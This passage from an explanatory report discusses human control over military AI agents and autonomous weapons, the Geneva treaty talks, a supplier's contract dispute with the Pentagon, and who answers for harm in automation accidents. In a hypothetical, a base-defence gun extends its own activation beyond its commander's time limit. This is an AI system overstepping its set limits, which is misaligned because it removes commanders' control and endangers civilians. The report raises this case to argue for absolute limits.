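The officer's estimated 95% also depends on the officer having the time and background to judge the question. Mirsky and colleagues warn that passing a decision to somebody who lacks them achieves little. If an agent sends a tired officer a single blurred image and allows ten seconds for an answer, the officer becomes responsible for a decision without being able to make it properly.

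For that reason, the rule should apply only to decisions the agent already has permission to make. The agent may calculate that moving the drone from the bridge is worthwhile, but if the commander reserved that decision, the agent must still ask. It also needs an instruction for when no answer comes, and the safest is usually to leave things as they are. Mirsky and colleagues collect ideas from several fields but don't report a test of the whole arrangement, so it is still only a plausible design.

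### The Air Force's planning trials

In a series of trials near Las Vegas in 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software with its battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets. The Air Force said that in one trial, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

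That is about 300 solutions per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to read them, so in practice the software would have to rank them and show the officer only the top few. A general involved in the work said some of the machine's plans weren't workable.

The Air Force reported better-quality options in a later trial. Human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best program's options met that standard. If those results hold up, they strongly support using such software to draft plans, because it would give staff up to about 17 more minutes to question the options.

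But the figures are preliminary and come from the Air Force itself. The 97% is the best program's result, so a commander can't use it to predict how an average one would perform. The trials also used set problems, in which the planners received the situation they had to solve. The results therefore don't cover cases where agents choose which information to look at, as in the search for launchers.

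### How to test an agent that chooses its own steps

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluating systems and found eight assumptions behind them. For example, testers assume they can describe a system's possible inputs and behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the rest. They also assume the system stays the same after the test, and that its parts behave much the same together as they did separately. Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions, because agents select their own sources, remember earlier work and delegate to other agents.

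An agent is also more likely to make an error on a longer task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 20 steps without an error in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of runs. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each starts from the result of the one before. An early misidentification can make every later step wrong, even if the agent carries them out competently.

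Richard and colleagues don't think that testers can currently support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for use in a headquarters". They propose ten narrower kinds of claim instead. Applied to the search for launchers, some of them would be:

- **A bounded mission.** The agent searches only a named area and uses only listed sources, and testers make no claim about its behaviour elsewhere.
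- **Correct steps as well as a correct answer.** Testers check how the agent found the launcher, because it may have found the right one by misreading a map.
- **Limits enforced by other software.** A separate program blocks any order to move the drone from the bridge, whatever the agent decides, much as run-time assurance does for an aircraft.
- **Known variation.** Testers run the same search many times and report how much the results differ.

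Even these claims would go out of date. An agent that has stored a month of reports is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, and somebody may have connected new agents to it. The paper therefore proposes defining the conditions under which evidence expires and naming an owner for any remaining uncertainty. Officials would have to keep renewing the decision to field the system. This would be slow and expensive, and a military in a hurry will be tempted to put off the renewals.

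The proposal is based on a document review and expert interviews, and several of its claims depend on test methods that aren't yet mature. It also doesn't cover how to evaluate supervision, which requires experiments with people and a system stable enough for them to learn how it behaves. A headquarters that followed all the paper's advice could have good evidence that an agent stays within its limits and still not know how many such agents one officer can supervise.

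## What human control should rules on autonomous weapons require?

Experiments can show how many machines an officer can supervise well, but governments have to decide how much human supervision to require for a weapon. They have discussed this at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. The main proposed standards are meaningful human control, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and meaningful human command. The phrases sound alike, but applying them to one weapon can show how they differ.

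Suppose a naval base expects a drone attack, and its commander switches a gun system to automatic for ten minutes. The gun may fire at anything within 3 km that is flying towards the base, below 500 m and faster than 40 m/s, if it does not identify itself as friendly. An operator watches the radar and can switch the gun off. A drone flying at 50 m/s crosses the 3 km in 60 seconds. If twelve arrive together, the operator has five seconds for each, which is not enough time to approve every shot.

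The commander checks the airspace before activating the gun. The nearest civilian aircraft is a rescue helicopter 30 km outside the area. At 60 m/s it could reach the area in 500 seconds, when the gun would still be active for another 100 seconds. It would fly low and fast towards the base without a military transponder, so it would meet every condition for firing.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought this phrase into the debate in 2013, and governments have never agreed on a definition. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that existing definitions share:

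- Operators have the training and the clear, reliable information they need to make informed decisions.
- Somebody can intervene effectively, with enough time to understand the situation and decide.
- Designers and testers have made sure that the weapon behaves predictably and reliably.
- People are accountable for the weapon from its design to its disposal.

The operator at the base can't judge each drone but could switch the gun off when the helicopter approaches, if the radar display reaches well beyond 3 km. If the display shows only the firing area, the helicopter won't appear until the gun may already shoot it. Under this standard, the commander may activate the gun only if the base has the wider display and an operator is watching it.

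The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a different account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to operate the system directly.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The commander has a reason to destroy the drones and a reason to spare the helicopter. The gun responds only to speed, height, direction and a radio reply, so it doesn't track the reason to spare the helicopter. Engineers could enable it to recognise helicopters. The commander could also end the activation after eight minutes, so that the gun and the procedure around it together respond to that reason.

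The **tracing** condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A commander who knows about the gun's weakness with helicopters satisfies this condition. But an engineer at the manufacturer could also satisfy it without telling the commander, which would not protect the helicopter's crew.

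Hepworth and colleagues object that "control" assumes constant oversight and a readiness to intervene at any moment. An enemy can jam the link this requires, and waiting for a human gives up the speed the armed forces wanted from the machine. This is a strong objection to a rule requiring a working link at all times, especially for a drone far behind enemy lines, but it is much weaker for a gun whose operator is in the next room. It also doesn't apply to tracking and tracing, which people can satisfy entirely through limits they set beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues concede that control needn't mean steering by remote control.

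A harder objection to the philosophers' account is that nobody knows how to test tracking in general. Testers can check whether the gun spares helicopters, but in a city the relevant reasons include a wounded soldier, a man raising his hands and a child carrying something that looks like a rifle, and no list of them would be complete. Defenders can reply that a machine nobody can test in a city shouldn't select people as targets there. That is reasonable, but they should acknowledge that it turns the standard into something close to a ban on such weapons in cities.

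### Context-appropriate judgement and control

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, and a group of governmental experts does the detailed work. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes the chair's background paper on the new phrase.

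On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to diplomats the following week. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise this control and judgement directly or indirectly.

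*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of the agreed measures. Under these measures, states should use autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility can't pass to a machine. States should also set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of the operation. They should be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible, and should guard against automation bias.

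The gun does well on this list because its activation is short, its area is small, it fires only at flying objects, and the operator can switch it off. The commander can't tell from the list whether the last 100 seconds matter, but probably can from existing law. International humanitarian law (the rules that protect people in war) requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and shortening the activation or telephoning the rescue service would be feasible.

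The main objection is that a state can stretch "context-appropriate" to cover whatever it wants to do. Panama complained at the September meeting that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The words "where feasible" have the same weakness, since a government could field a weapon with no off switch and argue that jamming would make the switch useless. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

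Supporters can answer that the law of war already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", because a single fixed rule would be too strict at sea or too loose in a city. In den Bosch also said that the risk-reduction measures depend on people being able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, which preserves some of what "predictability" meant. These are good arguments for a flexible principle, but they don't rule out also setting minimum requirements in the text for particular settings, such as a working off switch wherever civilians may be present.

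The standard's scope is also unclear. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target and cause death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An attack falls outside this description if the person planning or carrying it out chooses the specific target and when to attack it. The gun at the base fits the description because it selects which aircraft to shoot and could kill a helicopter's crew.

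An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called the system a "functionally integrated" combination. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording is looser. If a passing ship's radar sends the gun a track, that radar might count as part of the weapon and need its own legal review. The chair said the two versions mean the same thing. But the looser wording is useful when a chain of programs works together to find, rank and assign targets, because nobody can then exempt the chain by dividing it into parts.

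### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command by extending mission command from human subordinates to machines. They take the term from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives". These resemble the documents in which patients state beforehand which treatments they will accept.

Under this standard, the unit must have certified the gun, trained with it, checked the airspace and set firm limits. If the operator's switch failed at 14:01, the gun could continue operating until 14:10. Accountability depends on the controls and norms of the whole military team, not on whether one operator could have overridden the gun.

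Critics can argue that this lowers the standard, since a commander could meet it by giving a well-drafted order and then not supervising the system. The paper's fictional example supports them. An uncrewed vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has ordered it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey and to include a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle goes ahead. The commander approves the detour when it is already partly complete, and the paper treats the episode as a success for mission command.

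For an ambulance, that is probably the right decision. But suppose drones are still arriving at 14:10, the commander can't be reached, and the gun extends its own activation to serve the intent of protecting the base. It is then still active when the helicopter arrives at 14:11. A limit does not bind a machine that may relax it whenever the purpose seems to require it.

Advocates of command can reply that the story is about a rescue, and that a commander can make some limits absolute. They also point out that armed forces already train, promote and punish people through the chain of command, while a rule about intervention can leave a junior operator to take the blame for a decision made in five seconds. The reply works if the rules specify which limits no machine may relax. For weapons, these should include at least the limits on time, area and types of target.

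Another problem is that the paper makes the unit accountable, whereas the Australian doctrine it builds on gives command to one person. The standard would be stricter if it required a named commander as well as a team.

None of the texts discusses a case like the gun, so the table is an interpretation. Its second column uses the four-element version of meaningful human control.

| Situation | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate judgement and control | Meaningful human command |
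|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has a wide radar display and a working switch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The switch fails after a minute | The gun must stop | The gun may continue if a backup wasn't feasible | The gun may continue within its limits |
| Nobody has considered the helicopter | Not allowed | Not allowed, because of the duty to take precautions | Not allowed, because the limits are badly set |
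| The attack continues after ten minutes | A person must activate the gun again | A person must activate the gun again | Depends on whether the time limit is absolute |

The standards agree about careful and careless commanders. They differ most when contact fails or the plan runs out, which happens often in war.

### What the parties in Geneva want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose behaviour people can't predict and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In August it published a working paper on what the treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026). The ban on targeting people would not cover the gun, because it aims at drones. The Pentagon's directive likewise does not require its extra review for supervised weapons that defend a base against equipment. The ICRC and the US government therefore disagree less about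 this gun than their speeches suggest.

They differ more on weapons that search for targets, such as the drone that may have chosen its own target in Zaporizhzhia. If that drone was looking for propane tanks, a ban on targeting people wouldn't have applied, so the restrictions would have to cover it. Since 2021 the ICRC has suggested confining such weapons to places without civilians.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition joined Amnesty International in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026) that called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol to the 1980 convention. Such a protocol binds the states that join it.

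Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations. Austria argued in September that another round of discussions wouldn't resolve anything the experts had left open. Other supporters were more flexible. Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and political commitments, and France preferred a negotiating mandate but would settle for one that everyone could accept.

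The United States argues for a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changes and apply without waiting for ratification. It also says that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how humans exercise control.

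The American point about civilians has some merit, because a gun that shoots down drones over water may well save lives, but a treaty could allow that gun. Russia's position is weaker, because if each state decides what human control means, other states have little basis for objecting when one decides that launching a drone towards a city is enough control.

### The review conference of November 2026

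The convention's members hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Three weeks earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the convention's members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

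That majority had no force in Geneva, where one objection is enough to block a decision. The members couldn't even agree on an agenda or rules of procedure. They did endorse the experts' September report and adopt a new mandate. 日本時事新聞 compares it with the proposals:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
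| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | A document of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The adopted text never uses the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the members had a mandate "to elaborate" an instrument within two years, and news reports say "develop". A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed the members to aiming for a treaty. Under the adopted wording, they can write a complete set of rules and then decide that the rules are only guidance.

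The mandate still goes further than the previous one. In 2023, the members decided that the group should "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, the UN disarmament office, 2025). The group must now write the document itself, beginning with a session on 1–5 March 2027, and recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but a binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely because the group must adopt its recommendation by consensus. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the United States, Russia and Israel oppose the proposed binding rules.

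Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They wouldn't need anyone's permission, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving the work out of the convention could divide it. A protocol inside the convention also binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding laser weapons had 111 parties by May 2026, so 17 of the convention's members hadn't joined after three decades.

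### May a supplier forbid the use?

While governments argued over a standard, the American company Anthropic tried to enforce one by contract. Its agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using its AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said current models weren't reliable enough to run them. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage.

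Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether a supplier may forbid a particular military use. The president's June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position general policy for federal agencies.

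The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive, and that a commander can't plan an operation around a supplier that might object halfway through. Anthropic's best argument is that the engineers who built a model may know better than any officer where it fails. The tracing condition gives weight to both arguments, since it requires a person who understands the system as well as one who accepts responsibility for using it. A sensible arrangement would require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses and the Pentagon to test for them, so that neither has to rely on the other's good intentions.

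A contract is a weak substitute for law because the buyer can go to another supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. The wording OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. That clause restricts little at present, because the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can also change its policy.

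Anthropic's restriction was firmer but still open to interpretation. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. Under that definition, the gun at the naval base might have been acceptable as long as its operator could switch it off, but forbidden once the switch failed.

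## Who answers for harm when authority is shared with a machine?

Suppose the gun at the naval base shoots down the rescue helicopter. The causes would include the software that fired the gun, the operator who didn't reach the switch and the commander who chose ten minutes. Legal responsibility is narrower. It covers only the people and organisations that a court can punish or order to pay. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. An operator who had collapsed at the radar would be among the causes but wouldn't deserve blame. The state might owe the families compensation even if nobody deserved blame.

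"Responsible" can also mean having a duty before the event. A commander who skips the airspace check has neglected a duty even if no helicopter comes and there is no harm to blame anyone for. After a crash, investigators work backwards from the harm to the neglected duties, which is easier if somebody assigned those duties clearly beforehand.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as described, and otherwise the manufacturer is responsible.

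A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a bad order, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what it would learn. A system that learns by trial and error will make some errors even if its program is correct. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame.

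Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered a weapon that chooses its own target and does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. It would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned that the weapon could choose badly, or a commander who couldn't predict its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

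The usual reply is that commanders, designers and employers answer for the decision to delegate. A factory owner who buys a learning robot can't predict which mistakes it will make, but knows it will make some and can put up a fence. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer of the lift in his example might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings.

The reply leaves a small gap, because a machine may do something nobody could have foreseen even when everyone has taken reasonable care. But blameless accidents have always happened, and Matthias notes that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. The gap also explains few of the accidents so far. The MCAS and Patriot software didn't learn in use, and people knew about its faults or could have found them. The blame for those accidents was hard to divide because so many people had contributed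 to them.

### The moral crumple zone

When blame is hard to divide, it may all go to the person who was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's best evidence that this is more than ordinary scapegoating is how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot appears to have failed. In an earlier study of autopilot lawsuits, described in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), she and Tim Hwang found that responsibility stayed with pilots as automation did more of the flying.

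Elish doesn't claim that moral crumple zones always form. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The press reported those accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when journalists have to explain the event before investigators can.

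Her article is about public blame and not legal liability, but one of her examples later ended in a conviction. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

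### Air France 447 in court

Elish also used the crash of Air France flight 447 as an example, because American news reports had focused on the pilots' mistakes. On 21 May 2026, however, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out the faults. The court found that Airbus:

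- didn't display a message explaining the cause of the failure in its first seconds
- hadn't introduced a suitable stall-recovery procedure before the accident
- rated the failure of the speed sensors as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" could have led to the aircraft's grounding
- was slow to tell airlines about the danger.

Air France hadn't trained its crews for this failure and had made too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court said each fault had contributed to the deaths, indirectly but with certainty, and rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

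According to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court called Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", and the presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots. That makes sense as a judgement about blame, but the copilot who pulled the nose up was still a cause of the crash. Air France crews had met the same fault before without crashing, which shows that pilots could survive it and that both companies had been warned.

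The judgment supports Elish's view that the pilots took blame for conditions that other people had created. It also shows that a court can correct misplaced blame, though the correction took almost 17 years. Investigating judges had dropped the case in 2019, and a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found mistakes but no certain link to the crash. The conviction isn't final, since Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court in *AF447 Flight* (2026). The pilots had died, so the court never had to decide whether to punish them.

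On 28 September 2026 another Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people. The crew had left the anti-icing system off, and iced-up sensors led the aircraft to reduce engine power automatically, according to Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d'Air Algérie*. HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă* reports that the court rejected some of the prosecution's arguments about training, but convicted the airline because the captain hadn't had a proper skills check and the crew hadn't flown enough refresher flights after a period of inactivity. Spanish judges had closed their own case against Swiftair, so whether a company answers for a crash can depend on which country's courts hear the case.

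### The death of Wanda Holbrook

When a factory robot harms someone, the victim is often its operator. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts factory in Michigan. On 7 July 2015 she went to free a robot that had got stuck while reaching over a partly lowered wall into the next zone of an assembly line. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021) gives the most likely sequence of events.

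The factory's procedure required her to walk round to the next zone's door, press a button to shut that zone down, and lock the door open. She climbed over the wall instead, so the zone kept its power and robots could still reach in from the far side. The zone's sensors were so sensitive that a part shifting by four millimetres could make its holder appear empty. They apparently gave such a false reading, and a robot brought in another part and crushed her head.

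The wall she climbed was a barrier that would normally have risen when she shut down the first zone, but the fault she had come to fix had left the robot stuck across it. Within hours of her death, technicians reprogrammed the line so that opening one door would shut down all the zones involved.

Several organisations then disagreed about who should answer for the accident. The employer stopped paying her husband compensation in April 2016, arguing that she had acted outside the scope of her job, and later settled for $125,000, according to *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2020). The safety regulator had already fined the company $7,000 after finding that it wasn't using lockout, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*. But the court described lockout as mandatory at the factory. Both could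 be true if the company had a written procedure that its staff didn't follow.

The employer tried to put Holbrook in a moral crumple zone and partly failed. She broke the rules, and unlike the Air France pilots, she wasn't in a sudden emergency. But a designer should expect technicians to take a shortcut over a low wall. The judge let her husband's product liability claims against Prodomax, the integrator, go to trial. Prodomax settled confidentially midway through, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Whose Wife Was Killed by Factory Robot Settles Mid-Trial*, so no jury decided how to divide the fault.

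### What must a commander have known?

Military law can punish a commander who orders a crime. A separate doctrine, command responsibility, covers crimes the commander didn't order. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by their forces if they had effective control over those forces, knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

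This doctrine is hard to apply to machines. It requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which normally takes a guilty mind, and a weapon doesn't have one. The commander also can't punish the weapon afterwards.

The knowledge requirement is a further problem. A commander may learn that a particular platoon is beating prisoners, but usually knows only an error rate for a weapon. Suppose a drone mistakes a bus for a military lorry in one attack out of 200, and a commander approves 400 attacks. The chance of at least one such mistake is:

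1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Over many attacks, the commander can be fairly sure that a drone will hit a bus, but has no particular reason to expect it in any one attack. Prosecutors could try to charge the commander directly, without having to show that the weapon committed a crime. But for most crimes, the court requires proof that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowingly taking a one-in-200 risk probably isn't enough. The case becomes stronger if the commander receives reports of burnt-out buses and continues the attacks unchanged.

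Governments could close much of this gap by making it a crime to use such a weapon recklessly. They could also require a named commander to approve the weapon's limits and review its mistakes. If the whole unit were accountable, as under meaningful human command, a court would first have to establish what each member knew.

States can pay compensation without any of this proof. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air flight 655, without admitting liability. An American appeals court had dismissed the families' lawsuit in 1992, including their claims against companies that helped build Aegis.

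### Who pays and who is punished?

The details depend on the country, but the usual positions are roughly these:

| Setting | Person nearest the machine | Organisation in charge | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The pilot has final authority and can lose their licence or face prosecution | The airline compensates passengers, up to a limit without proof of fault, and may face prosecution | The manufacturer can face claims over defects and, in some countries, prosecution |
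| Factory | The worker is often the victim, and their own mistake may reduce the damages | The employer pays compensation and fines; in the US, workers usually can't sue it | The integrator and the robot maker can face claims over defects |
| Armed forces | The commander or operator can face trial, usually only with proof of intent or knowledge | The state answers to other states for what its forces do | The supplier has strong protection from lawsuits in the US over weapons used in combat |

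Makers of autonomous systems are most exposed to liability in factories, partly because injured workers often can't sue their employers. They are least exposed in war, where a state that wants safer weapons has to demand them in its contracts.

Courts sometimes assign blame beyond the person closest to the accident. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company over the Überlingen collision. Individuals at manufacturers seldom face trial, and an American jury acquitted the one Boeing employee charged over MCAS.

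### What the EU's new liability rules change for software

Holbrook's husband argued that the program controlling the assembly line wasn't a product, so that he could bring an ordinary negligence claim and avoid Michigan's cap on damages in product cases. The judge ruled that the program was a product and dismissed the negligence claim. According to Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), American courts have mostly held that software isn't a product, and this decision may be an outlier.

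The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it is sold inside a robot or separately. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

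Makers also remain liable for changes within their control after the sale. A robot maker is liable for harm caused by an update that disables a speed limit, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective, so a maker can't escape liability just by showing that the robot learned a dangerous movement after delivery.

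This closes part of Matthias's gap. If his lift learned a behaviour that injured the executive, even a careful maker might have to pay compensation. The missed meeting wouldn't count, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A maker can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

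In a case like Holbrook's, an employer's failure to enforce lockout wouldn't reduce what the integrator owed the family, though the technician's decision to climb the wall might. The directive also helps claimants who can't examine the software themselves. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

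### Recording who ordered what

Disclosure helps only if the machine or its owner kept a record. To work out who had control and what they knew, investigators need:

- each order, with its time, its sender and the authority behind it
- the machine's mode, and who or what changed it
- the readings that the machine received and the information that it displayed
- every attempted override, and whether the machine obeyed
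- the software version and the limits in force.

Airliners come closest to this, because regulators require them to carry recorders for flight data and cockpit sound. Even so, the data recorder on Air France 447 stored the speed shown on the left-hand pilot's display but not the right-hand one, so nobody knows exactly what speed the copilot at the controls saw.

Factories have no general equivalent. The judge in the Holbrook case wrote that the reasons for Holbrook's actions were unknown and that it wasn't clear exactly what had happened. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require control systems to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years, and a record of safety decisions for one year. A company that reprograms a line within hours of a death should first save a copy of the old program.

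For weapons, no treaty requires a log of each attack. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for auditable data sources and design documents, which would help investigators examine how engineers built a weapon but wouldn't show who activated it. Since a drone's log may not survive the attack, armed forces could at least record the order and its limits before launch. For the gun at the naval base, the most useful entry might be how far out the commander checked for aircraft before switching it to automatic.
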